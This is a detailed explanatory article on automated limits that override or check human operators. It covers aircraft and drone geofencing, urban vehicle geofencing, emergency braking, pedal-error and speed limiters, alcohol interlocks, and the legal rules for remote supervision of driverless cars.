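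*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proposes a single filter to prevent both collisions and entry into forbidden zones, though researchers have tried this only in theory and simulation. The filter cannot do both when every escape route crosses the boundary. It should probably let the aircraft cross in that case, because the collision is the more certain harm. But a hijacker who could fake a signal from an approaching aircraft could then get into the zone.

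False position data are a bigger weakness. Lee acknowledged that a passenger with the right radio could jam GPS, and he planned for the aircraft to fall back on gyroscopes and airport beacons. Jamming is fairly easy to detect because the signal disappears. A forged signal gives the aircraft a false position, so it could let a hijacker into a forbidden zone or turn an innocent flight away from a zone it isn't near. Lee's team wanted help from navigation specialists with this problem.

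A crew can ignore a GPS it distrusts, but it could not have ignored Soft Walls. However, pilots don't always notice when their GPS position is false. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), researchers fed false positions to pilots on three simulated flights. The false positions misled some pilots, and more serious cases ended in a dangerously low approach or a near stall. More experienced pilots were less prone to some biases, such as anchoring on a first impression, but pilots at every experience level showed confirmation bias.

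Duane Woerth, then president of the Air Line Pilots Association, made a more general objection. He told Richard (2003), in *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism*, that every component will at some point fail at the worst time, and that crews must be able to overcome the failure. Lee replied that people are less reliable than computers. Even if that is true on average, it does not address Woerth's concern about what a crew can do once the computer has failed. The crew flying from Bilbao in 2014 recovered by switching off part of the system that was pushing the plane's nose down, but Lee's design deliberately left out any such option.

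The number of flights makes this objection stronger. A security consultant quoted by Salon put US traffic at 35,000 flights a day, or nearly 13 million a year. If Soft Walls wrongly took control once in ten million flights, it would do so about once a year in the United States alone. Attacks like those of 2001 are much rarer, and locked cockpit doors have since made them harder. A false refusal would usually do far less harm than such an attack, but Soft Walls would still have had to be extraordinarily reliable to prevent more harm than it caused.

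Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, joined the project. According to Flight International, it asked the US Department of Defense for money to test the algorithms in high-fidelity simulators and eventually in aircraft. Don Winter, its director of research and development, found pilots "openly hostile", which surprised him because the alternatives included being shot at. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) covers a simulator version.

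Most airliners of the time had mechanical controls and would have needed a different installation, perhaps through the autopilot. Lee expected certification to cost more than the hardware and software. Seven years later, in a draft textbook, Lee and Seshia (2010) still described what the system would do "if implemented" and called it "rather futuristic". No airline appears to have installed it.

### Drones that would not take off

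A hard boundary is much easier to justify on a drone, which has nobody on board and can usually hover or land when it reaches one. Before the F-16 flights, Singletary and colleagues' blending method had stopped a four-rotor drone flying at over 100 km/h without letting it cross a virtual wall. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes drones that take orders from a language model. In one test, a script commanded a real drone to fly to a point 30 metres outside its permitted area. The server refused the target, and the drone held its position, then landed normally.

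DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). Near an airport, a drone might not take off at all. Users with a good reason to fly could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced the US blocks with warnings. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app displays an alert that the user can dismiss, so a hard limit became a soft one. DJI had begun the same change in the UK, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and extended it to the remaining EU countries in January 2025, according to DJI (2025).

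DJI's reasons were that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that its drones were refusing flights that should have been allowed. The FAA can approve a flight near an airport almost instantly through an automated service, but the user then had to wait for DJI to review a separate application by hand. DJI's map also followed an international template for the airspace around airports, which did not always match the FAA's. Police and fire crews had to apply to DJI too, and Colorado published a model letter, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, for them to send on headed paper.

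These complaints are fair, but they don't show that DJI had to remove the blocks. It could have loaded the FAA's map and made the drones unlock automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight. DJI also wrote that the system had always been a tool for education, "not an enforcement" tool, which is hard to reconcile with a system that blocked takeoff.

DJI announced the change ten days after the US Department of Commerce took a step towards banning its drones. Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that some suspected retaliation. DJI denied this, and the earlier changes in Europe support the denial. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, warned that the change could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

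DJI argued that enforcement had become easier because drones must now broadcast an identifying signal called Remote ID. A writer for Commercial UAV News disagreed, citing the technical limits of some of these signals and probably low compliance among owners of older drones. Remote ID helps the police find someone who is flying or has flown a drone near a runway, whereas a block can stop the drone from taking off.

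The law requires less than DJI used to provide. The FAA "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", according to a spokesperson quoted in PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). The pilot must still get permission to fly in controlled airspace. EU product rules require most new consumer drones above the lightest class to have "geo-awareness", meaning they load official maps and alert the pilot to a possible breach. A manufacturer may add a block, but the block must not endanger the flight, and the drone must alert the pilot when it takes effect.

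DJI's policy may matter less to future American buyers. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission barred authorisation of new foreign-made drones, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. Other manufacturers will therefore largely decide whether new models block flights or warn pilots.

Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of incidents before and after the change. DJI wrote that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but gave no figures. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but pilots who glimpse a drone can rarely tell who made it, let alone whether its owner had installed the update. Even a clear rise in reports after January 2025 would therefore not prove that removing the blocks caused it.

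Individual cases don't show whether the blocks worked either. Days before the change, a DJI drone hit and damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The block was still in force, but Moore notes that the aircraft's path that day seems to have stayed outside the restricted airspace, so a geofence based on those restrictions might not have stopped the drone. The blocks probably prevented some careless flights, but they are unlikely to have stopped many determined people, who could buy software to remove them or build a drone without any.

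### Lorries in Stockholm

In April 2017 a man drove a hijacked lorry down a crowded shopping street in Stockholm and killed five people. In response, the Swedish government commissioned trials of geofencing in cities. The partners included Volvo, Scania and the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg, according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Geofencing*, and demonstrations began in 2018. *Sweden's solution to vehicle rampage attacks* (Davies, 2018) describes a system that could slow vehicles in certain areas or keep them out.

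Later trials dealt more with everyday traffic than with terrorism. *Implementing geofencing in Swedish cities* (Herslöf, 2023) lists Stockholm's small tests. Six delivery vehicles adapted their speed on Hornsgatan, one concrete lorry used a digital permit for heavy transport, and one vehicle tested safer exits from building sites. On a bus line described in CTCN's *Geofencing Helps Increase Safety and Reduce Environmental Impact from Transport*, geofencing limited speed and made hybrid buses switch to electric drive at set points.

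All of these uses depend on the operator's cooperation, which an attacker won't give. A geofence can stop a hijacked lorry only if the lorry has the equipment and the hijacker can't disable it. Even if new lorries had it, an attacker could steal an old one. Keeping all lorries out of a shopping street would also stop deliveries, so capping their speed near walking pace would make more sense. Maria Krafft of the Swedish Transport Administration, quoted by the Swedish transport research platform CLOSER, thought geofencing could help against such attacks but had to be combined with city design. Steel bollards, for example, work regardless of a lorry's software.

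Position errors also cause more trouble in a city than in the air. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, and an error of 30 metres can make a lorry appear to be on the wrong street. If a lorry on a main road slows to walking pace because its computer has placed it in the pedestrian street next door, it endangers the traffic behind. However, a lorry can normally stop safely, so a false refusal is less serious for it than for Lee's airliner.

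### Emergency orders to driverless fleets

A fixed map can't include new emergencies, such as a fire that started five minutes ago. California firefighters had complained for years about driverless cars that blocked their engines or drove into emergency scenes, and the state responded with a law that lets officials create a geofence on the spot. According to the text published by FindLaw (2025), the law took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board.

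1. A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder sends the company a message that identifies the area, for example by an address, an intersection or coordinates, and says how long the order will last.
2. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. If the emergency goes on, the official can extend the order.

The two-minute deadline is for the company to send the instruction, not for the cars to leave the area. Some news reports blur this difference. An earlier, stricter draft of the state's regulations prohibited driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency allowed them back. The revised draft from the California DMV (2026), which issues the permits, instead requires the company to direct its vehicles to leave or stay away. The adopted rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, keep that wording.

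The weaker version is more realistic, since a car boxed in behind a fire engine cannot obey an order to leave immediately. But a company could then send the message on time and still have a car in the way. The DMV has kept some power over the result, stating that vehicles which violate the restriction "may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension" (quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). That threat probably deters companies more than a fine would. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told ABC7 News that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*).

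California's geofence depends on a communication link, so the state has accepted the risk that Lee most wanted to avoid. Someone who impersonated a dispatcher might clear driverless cars from a district or keep them out of it. The law allows "commonly available communication methods", which make orders easy to send but may also make them easier to forge. Companies have 30 business days to set up the process with an official who wants to issue orders, and they could use that time to agree on how to check who is calling. A forged order would also do less damage here than on an airliner, since the cars would mostly take another route.

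The law also provides a backup for vehicles already inside the area. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. If a car is blocking a hydrant, this call may help a firefighter more than the geofence does.

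## Limits on a driver's accelerator and speed

In an ordinary car, the driver still decides how fast to go. Most systems that slow a car automatically let the driver override them by pressing the accelerator firmly. The exceptions are narrow, and regulators have argued over nearly all of them.

### Why the car obeys the pedal

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. It is a soft limit, in the terms used earlier, because the driver can override it. Under UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in cars, the driver can interrupt the braking with any action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pushing the accelerator right down. Tesla's owner's manual lists hard acceleration among the things that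 end automatic braking.

One reason to let the accelerator override automatic braking is that sensors make mistakes. A car that brakes for a shadow on a motorway may be hit from behind, and pressing the accelerator is the driver's quickest way to cancel the braking. The driver may also have information that the car lacks. Someone caught between the closing barriers of a level crossing should drive through the barrier, which the sensors register as an obstacle.

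The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic expects a driver to control the vehicle. Since 2016 it has accepted assistance systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. In 2022 a UN working party discussed Japan's *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022). OICA, the carmakers' association, noted that regulators had so far not accepted "overriding the driver" even in simple systems such as automatic braking. The German expert said that such systems would need regulation for that reason, and the French expert asked about false positives.

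Letting the accelerator override automatic braking probably does little harm in the crashes the system was designed for, because a distracted driver seldom presses hard on the accelerator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found that cars with automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without it. A US rule from 2024 would require the system on light vehicles from September 2029. But *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure whether, when or in what form the rule will take effect.

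### A full press in Texas

Automatic braking and driver assistance help much less when the danger comes from the driver pressing the accelerator. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

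According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, this is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains fully responsible for driving. Data from the car showed that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Some accounts call the system Autopilot, which is Tesla's name for a simpler package. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, so The Next Web goes too far in reporting that the agency had found the driver, not the software, to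 be the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating separately, in one of 46 "special crash" investigations it has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance and self-driving technology over the past decade.

A pedal reading of 100 per cent does not show why the pedal was down. The driver could have been impatient, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with a foot on it. The car could not tell which from the pedal alone, but it also had other information. If it accelerated from 30 mph at 4 m/s², which a Model 3 can easily manage, it needed about four and a half seconds and 100 metres to reach 70 mph. A driver overtaking on a country road may well want full power for that long, but hardly anyone needs it on a 30 mph street that is about to end.

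A safety filter like the one described earlier could have started braking while the car still had room to stop. Even a 40 mph cap would have limited the car's kinetic energy to about a third of what it had at 70. But either system would disobey a driver who might have a good reason to go fast, and the manufacturer would probably be blamed when the system was wrong.

### Pedal-error control

Regulators have accepted one exception, for cars that are stationary or barely moving. Pedal-error control limits acceleration when the driver appears to have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. UN Regulation No. 175, which sets the standard, has been in force since 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations (2025), but each country decides whether to require the equipment. Japan proposed the regulation because its older drivers are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal,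 according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The regulation covers only vehicles without a clutch pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors of this kind involved automatics.

Japan's transport ministry summarises the test in MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*:

1. The car stands 1.0 metre from an obstacle, and in another run 1.5 metres.
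2. The tester pushes the accelerator all the way down.
3. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle. It also passes if it hits at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have without the system.

The car must also give the driver a visual warning.

The speeds in these tests are low. A car accelerating from rest at 4 m/s² reaches about 10 km/h after 1 metre and 12.5 km/h after 1.5 metres. To pass, it would have to hit the obstacle at no more than about 7 km/h in the first run and 8 km/h in the second. Presumably, a larger benefit than the lower impact speed is that the car does not keep accelerating, for example through a shop window, when a driver mistakes the accelerator for a failed brake and presses harder.

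In January 2026, Japan adopted a revision that widened the requirements (MLIT, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！*, 2026). The dates for the original version come from MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*.

| | Original requirement | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Pedestrians as well |
| Car's initial state | Stationary | Stationary or creeping forward with the brake released |
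| Vehicles covered | Cars for fewer than 10 people | Goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes as well |
| Dates in Japan | New models from September 2028, imports a year later | New models from September 2030, existing models from September 2032 |

The test for a creeping car is easier to pass, because a car that hits the obstacle can still pass if it began limiting acceleration by the moment of impact.

A driver can still override the function. The regulation allows drivers to switch it off, provided the car displays that it is off, and sets conditions for it to come back on. Japan Today also lists signs that the driver means to accelerate, such as having just braked, driving uphill or using a turn signal. Toyota (2020) looked for such signs when it built a version that works without any obstacle ahead. Its engineers compared crashes in which drivers had floored the wrong pedal with data from connected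 cars, and excluded situations where people accelerate hard on purpose, such as turning right across traffic or pulling away from a temporary stop. They defined the remaining cases as abnormal pedal use.

Most measurements of the benefit come from Toyota, which surveyed car-park accidents involving three models, including cars with its sonar-based braking system. The survey covered about 63,000 vehicles, according to AutoDeal, and Toyota reported around 70 per cent fewer pedal-error accidents with the system. This is a manufacturer's figure for its own product, and it applies only to car parks.

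Pedal errors occur throughout driving, not only when drivers start off or park, according to TRL, a British transport research organisation. Transport Canada's *ACPE* (2026) examined recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes and found that Regulation No. 175 would not have required the car to intervene in any of them. An earlier UN summary on GlobalAutoRegs had put the number at "only a few". One of the three cars Transport Canada tested was a 2025 Model 3, the same model and year as the car in Katy. A car travelling at 30 mph on an open street is far outside what the regulation covers.

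South Korea's proposed rule would have the same gap. In July 2024 a driver in central Seoul accelerated to over 100 km/h and killed nine people. He blamed the car, but prosecutors concluded that he had pressed the wrong pedal. The government later proposed requiring pedal-error control on new passenger cars from January 2029, to the same technical level as the UN standard, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*. That standard would not require a car to intervene at speeds close to that of the Seoul crash.

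Extending the function to moving cars is harder because there is so little time to intervene. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, by Smith, Sherony and colleagues, reports that more than half of the drivers who apparently pressed the wrong pedal had under two seconds before impact. Just over a quarter pressed the accelerator to 99 per cent or more, so a system that waits for a full press would miss most of them. The researchers excluded hard presses from a standstill because they assumed these were deliberate, so the figures describe moving cars better than parked ones.

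Cutting the power may not be enough either. Smith (2022), in *Pedal Misapplication*, simulated how a system would have performed in real crashes and found the benefit "largely underwhelming" unless the car also braked. Smith's estimates of how common pedal misapplication is range from 0.2 per cent of crashes, based on written crash descriptions, to 4.3 per cent, based on data recorders that cannot show what the driver intended. Driving studies with in-car video gave 1.1 per cent. This wide range makes it harder to judge whether the benefits would justify the cost.

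Work on wider rules has started. Transport Canada wants to study obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, how fast drivers press the pedal, and tests for false positives. Japan's crash-rating programme plans to score pedal-error control in moving cars from fiscal 2027 at the earliest, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*. According to GlobalAutoRegs, no vehicle had been certified even to the existing standard as of May 2026, although many already had some version of the function.

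### Speed assistance in Europe

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance. The car works out the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver exceeds it, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or gradually reduce power, depending on what the manufacturer has chosen.

EU law explicitly requires intelligent speed assistance to let drivers exceed the speed limit. Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, though it comes back on at the next start. Heavy lorries, however, have a hard limit of 90 km/h on any road.

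British trials in the 2000s offer an estimate of how much an override reduces the safety benefit of a speed limiter. Oliver Carsten and colleagues at the University of Leeds had drivers use cars with a limiter they could override. From the changes in speed, the team estimated that a warning alone would prevent about 3 per cent of injury crashes, a limiter with an override 12 per cent, and a limiter without one 29 per cent. The drivers with the most to gain from the limiter also tended to override it most. The size of the reduction remains uncertain, because the team predicted these figures from speeds rather than crash counts, and the European rule is too recent for its effect to show clearly in accident figures.

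The main argument for keeping the override is that cars misread speed limits. A camera may pick up the sign for an exit road while the car is still on the motorway, and a limiter without an override would then slow the car to 50 km/h in front of fast traffic. To reduce this risk, a limiter could avoid braking hard and ignore sudden drops in the limit that the map does not confirm. It would then miss some real limits, but would still stop someone from driving at 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

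### Speed limiters ordered by a court

Some American states are trying a stricter limiter on drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. One reason is that many people whose licences are suspended drive anyway, and a limiter at least makes them drive more slowly. Another is that it lets them keep getting to work.

A Virginia law effective 1 July 2026 lets courts order speed-limiting devices for certain reckless drivers, including some caught at over 100 mph. Washington State passed a similar law in 2025, which takes effect in 2029. It is named after the initials of four people killed near Seattle in 2024 by a driver doing about 112 mph. Washington, D.C. has also passed a law to set up a programme. No federal rule requires speed assistance in ordinary cars.

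No reoffending figures exist yet for court-ordered limiters. The nearest evidence is from New York City, which fitted speed limiters to some of its own vehicles. A federal evaluation found that the time drivers spent at more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 per cent, even though they could override the device for 15 seconds at the press of a button. City employees know that their employer is checking, but convicted speeders may try harder to get round the device, most simply by driving someone else's car.

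### Alcohol interlocks

The evidence for alcohol interlocks, which courts have been ordering for decades, is much better. In the United States, the breath test required to start the car typically has a threshold of 0.02 per cent blood alcohol. The device requires more samples during the journey, so that a driver who has been drinking cannot get around the test by having a sober friend start the car. If the driver fails one of these later tests, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not cut the engine, because a car that loses power in traffic is dangerous.

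A 2011 review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that rearrests for drink-driving fell by a median of 67 per cent while an interlock was fitted. After it was removed, the rate returned to about that of other offenders. This suggests that the device works mostly by preventing journeys, with little lasting effect on the driver's behaviour. It is still very useful, and the findings suggest that courts should leave interlocks in place for longer when a driver keeps failing the test.

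Interlocks have a smaller effect on crashes, because most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction and so no interlock. IIHS researchers linked state laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers to 16 per cent fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes. Every US state has some form of interlock law, and most now cover first offenders. The EU requires only that new cars have a standard means of connecting an interlock.

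### The stalled rule on impaired drivers

An interlock in every car would reach people who have never been caught drink-driving, but few sober drivers would put up with blowing into a tube every morning. In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require technology that measures alcohol or recognises impaired driving without any action from the driver. The car must then "prevent or limit" its own operation. NHTSA asked for public comments but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and the rule remains stalled as of December 2026.

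Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and worry about surveillance and drivers being left stranded. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to block funding for it. Supporters cite an IIHS estimate that keeping drunk drivers off the road could prevent more than 9,000 deaths a year.

False refusals are the strongest objection. Americans make very roughly 600 million driving trips a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand would stop about 600,000 sober trips a day. In surveys, American adults have reported about 127 million drink-driving trips a year, or 350,000 a day. Even if the detector caught all of these, it would stop more sober trips than drunk ones. Survey respondents probably underreport, but the detector would still need to be far more accurate than 99.9 per cent before most people would accept being refused outright.

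A milder response would make errors more tolerable. The car could ask for a breath sample after a positive reading, or let the driver continue at reduced speed. The words "or limit" seem to allow that. Other countries have settled for warnings. In August 2026, Japan announced plans to require new models from 2031 to have systems that detect distraction and drowsiness, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers*. The systems alert the driver with alarms and vibrations in the steering wheel.

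### Deliberate attacks

On 19 December 2016 Anis Amri hijacked a Scania lorry, shot its driver and drove the lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin, killing eleven people. The lorry stopped after 70 or 80 metres. Nine days later the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported, citing investigators, that automatic braking had stopped it. Many later articles repeat this as fact.

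It is plausible that automatic braking stopped the lorry. The EU had required it on most new heavy lorries since 2015. If the lorry was doing about 60 km/h and braked at 5 m/s², it would have needed just under 30 metres to stop, so braking would have started some 40 to 50 metres into the market. That fits a system that reacted to a large object or to the collisions themselves, rather than to the people in front.

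The evidence is thin, though. The story rests on one joint news investigation with unnamed sources, and there appears to be no public technical reconstruction based on the lorry's brake data. The rules at the time required the system to respond to other vehicles, not to pedestrians or wooden stalls, and to cut the speed by only 10 or 20 km/h in front of a stationary vehicle. A hard press on the accelerator could probably have cancelled the braking, so the account also depends on Amri not having pressed hard enough. Damage to the lorry or Amri's own actions could also have stopped it. In the Nice attack five months earlier, a lorry travelled well over a kilometre and 86 people died. The frequent comparison with Berlin doesn't show what the brakes did, because the two attacks differed in too many other ways. Automatic braking probably played a part in Berlin, but policy should not rely on that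 assumption.

Later attackers have used newer vehicles. The man who drove into the Magdeburg Christmas market in December 2024, killing six people, had hired a BMW X3. The attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans twelve days later had hired an electric Ford pickup. Whatever automatic braking those vehicles had did not stop either attack in time. Most systems treat pressing the accelerator as a sign that the driver should be obeyed, and a driver who wants to hit people will be pressing it.

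Removing the override whenever the car detects people ahead would deal with that, but would trap a driver trying to escape a violent crowd. A speed cap near walking pace seems a better compromise. The driver could still get away slowly, and a car at 10 km/h has a thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h. Pedal-error control already limits acceleration when the driver of a stationary car floors the pedal with a pedestrian ahead. Attackers generally arrive at speed, so the cap would have to work in moving cars and brake as well as cut power.

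As with Sweden's geofencing, a determined attacker with time to prepare could still disable the equipment or steal an older car. Attacks are also rare, so a cap would be hard to justify for them alone. The better argument is that a cap would also work when drivers press the wrong pedal or pass out at the wheel. These cases are far more common, and the drivers would not have disabled the sensors beforehand.

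## Checking instructions from remote supervisors

People outside a driverless car can influence where it goes. When roadworks block its lane, for example, and its software can't find a way past, the car can send a request to someone in a control room. That person gives information or advice, while the software continues to drive. The industry calls this remote assistance. Companies call the remote supervisors who provide it agents, specialists or "tacticians", among other titles.

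### How a car gets help

Waymo had about 3,000 driverless taxis in February 2026. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when one of them needs help:

1. The car reaches, say, a building site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Its software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close.
2. A remote supervisor looks at live pictures from the outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what happened a moment ago.
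3. The supervisor answers the question, asks for a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
4. The onboard software compares this advice with its latest sensor readings. It can follow the advice, reject it or stop the car.
5. If it follows the advice, it works out the steering and braking itself and keeps watching for hazards.

The car can decline at step 4, and can still stop during step 5 if the situation changes.

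In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work, and all of them said their vehicles check remote instructions in some way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Ryan McNamara, replying for Waymo, cited a video in which a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the supervisor proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. According to McNamara, the software resolves most of the questions it sends to staff before anyone answers them.

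These are the companies' descriptions of their own products. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars get help, so nobody outside the companies can work out how often a car rejects or follows bad advice.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link, and research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make this dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 4 metres in that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American control rooms and 250 to those in the Philippines. A remote driver would face roughly double these delays, because the picture has to arrive before the command can go back.

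Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving does. The supervisor takes seconds to answer anyway, so the advice is always slightly out of date, and the check in the car has to make up for that. Waymo had about 70 supervisors on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars in its fleet, which is too few for them to be driving the cars in the ordinary sense.

Tesla staff can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph, according to Karen Steakley's reply for Tesla. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a supervisor prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Both companies have a reasonable case for these exceptions, since a car stuck in a live traffic lane is in danger and its own software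 may have failed.

Philip Koopman, the driverless car safety expert quoted earlier on fines, rejects the distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right that "advice" can decide what a car does, even if the person giving it never touches a steering wheel. The distinction still matters to engineers, because a car that depends on a remote operator's reflexes needs a far better radio link than one that can stop by itself.

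A driverless service can also depend heavily on people, even when the cars drive themselves. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point during the worst of the outage. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. So many cars requested it at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

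### Ten requirements in German law

Germany has made the onboard check a legal requirement. Its Road Traffic Act, published as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), has covered cars without drivers since 2021. The act calls the remote supervisor the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, who must be a human being. Section 1e(2) lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. In the wording in force, last amended on 12 May 2026, the equipment must:

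1. drive within an approved area without a driver or constant remote monitoring;
2. obey traffic rules and avoid accidents, with human life as the highest priority and no weighing of lives by personal characteristics;
3. enter a minimal risk condition if the car could continue only by breaking traffic law;
4. in that case, propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to decide on them;
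5. check any manoeuvre that the supervisor sets and, if it would endanger road users or bystanders, enter a minimal risk condition instead of performing it;
6. report any impairment of its functions to the supervisor immediately;
7. recognise its own limits, and enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches one, develops a relevant fault or comes to the edge of its area;
8. allow the supervisor or the passengers to deactivate it at any time, and then enter a minimal risk condition;
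9. signal in good time when it needs an approval or a deactivation, and report its own status;
10. maintain stable radio links protected against unauthorised interference, and enter a minimal risk condition if the link fails or someone accesses it without permission.

The act defines a minimal risk condition as the car standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill sent to parliament, differed slightly from the current law. No. 8 of the bill gave only the supervisor the power to deactivate the car. No. 10 required "sufficiently secure" links, while the law now requires them to be stable and protected from interference. No. 5 has not changed since the bill.

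Under section 1f(2), the supervisor, too, must assess a proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the data from the car are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The bill had only the condition about the data. The law therefore requires checks by both a person, who may understand the scene better, and software, which has fresher readings.

No. 5 covers only danger to people, so it does not apply to a manoeuvre that would only scratch a parked car, although no. 2 still requires the car to avoid damage. Read literally, it also covers only a manoeuvre that the supervisor has *set*, which section 1e(3) allows when the car cannot cope by itself. It does not mention a manoeuvre that the car proposed under no. 4 and the supervisor approved, presumably because the drafters assumed that the software had already checked its own proposal. But the road can change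 while the supervisor is deciding, and the general duty in no. 2 to avoid accidents then has to cover the new danger.

### Refusing to move but not to stop

Under no. 5 the car can refuse an instruction to move, but no. 8 has no such exception for an instruction to stop. If the supervisor deactivates the system, the car must go into a minimal risk condition even if its software detects no reason to.

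This asymmetry makes sense because a car that wrongly stays still usually just causes delay, whereas one that wrongly moves can kill someone. The person pressing the stop button may also know about a fault that the software cannot detect, and software that could reject the stop command would be hardest to stop when it was malfunctioning.

Stopping can be dangerous too, for instance on a level crossing or in a tunnel with a fire. The act partly allows for this. The supervisor decides that the car will stop, but the car stops itself and must choose the safest place possible. A car on the rails should therefore drive off them before stopping. This works only if the software recognises where the car is and the car can still drive.

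No. 10 is strict about the radio link. If every dropped connection counts as a failed link, a car has to stop whenever it loses its signal under a bridge, so operators need overlapping networks. American companies describe similar behaviour. Motional says its cars carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if they lose the connection while getting help, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

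### The European and UN rules

The EU approves driverless vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which calls the remote supervisor a "remote intervention operator". This person may:

- activate, restart or deactivate the system;
- request a minimal risk manoeuvre;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the car has proposed, while it is standing still;
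- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the stationary car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h;
- change the route or the stops;
- help passengers.

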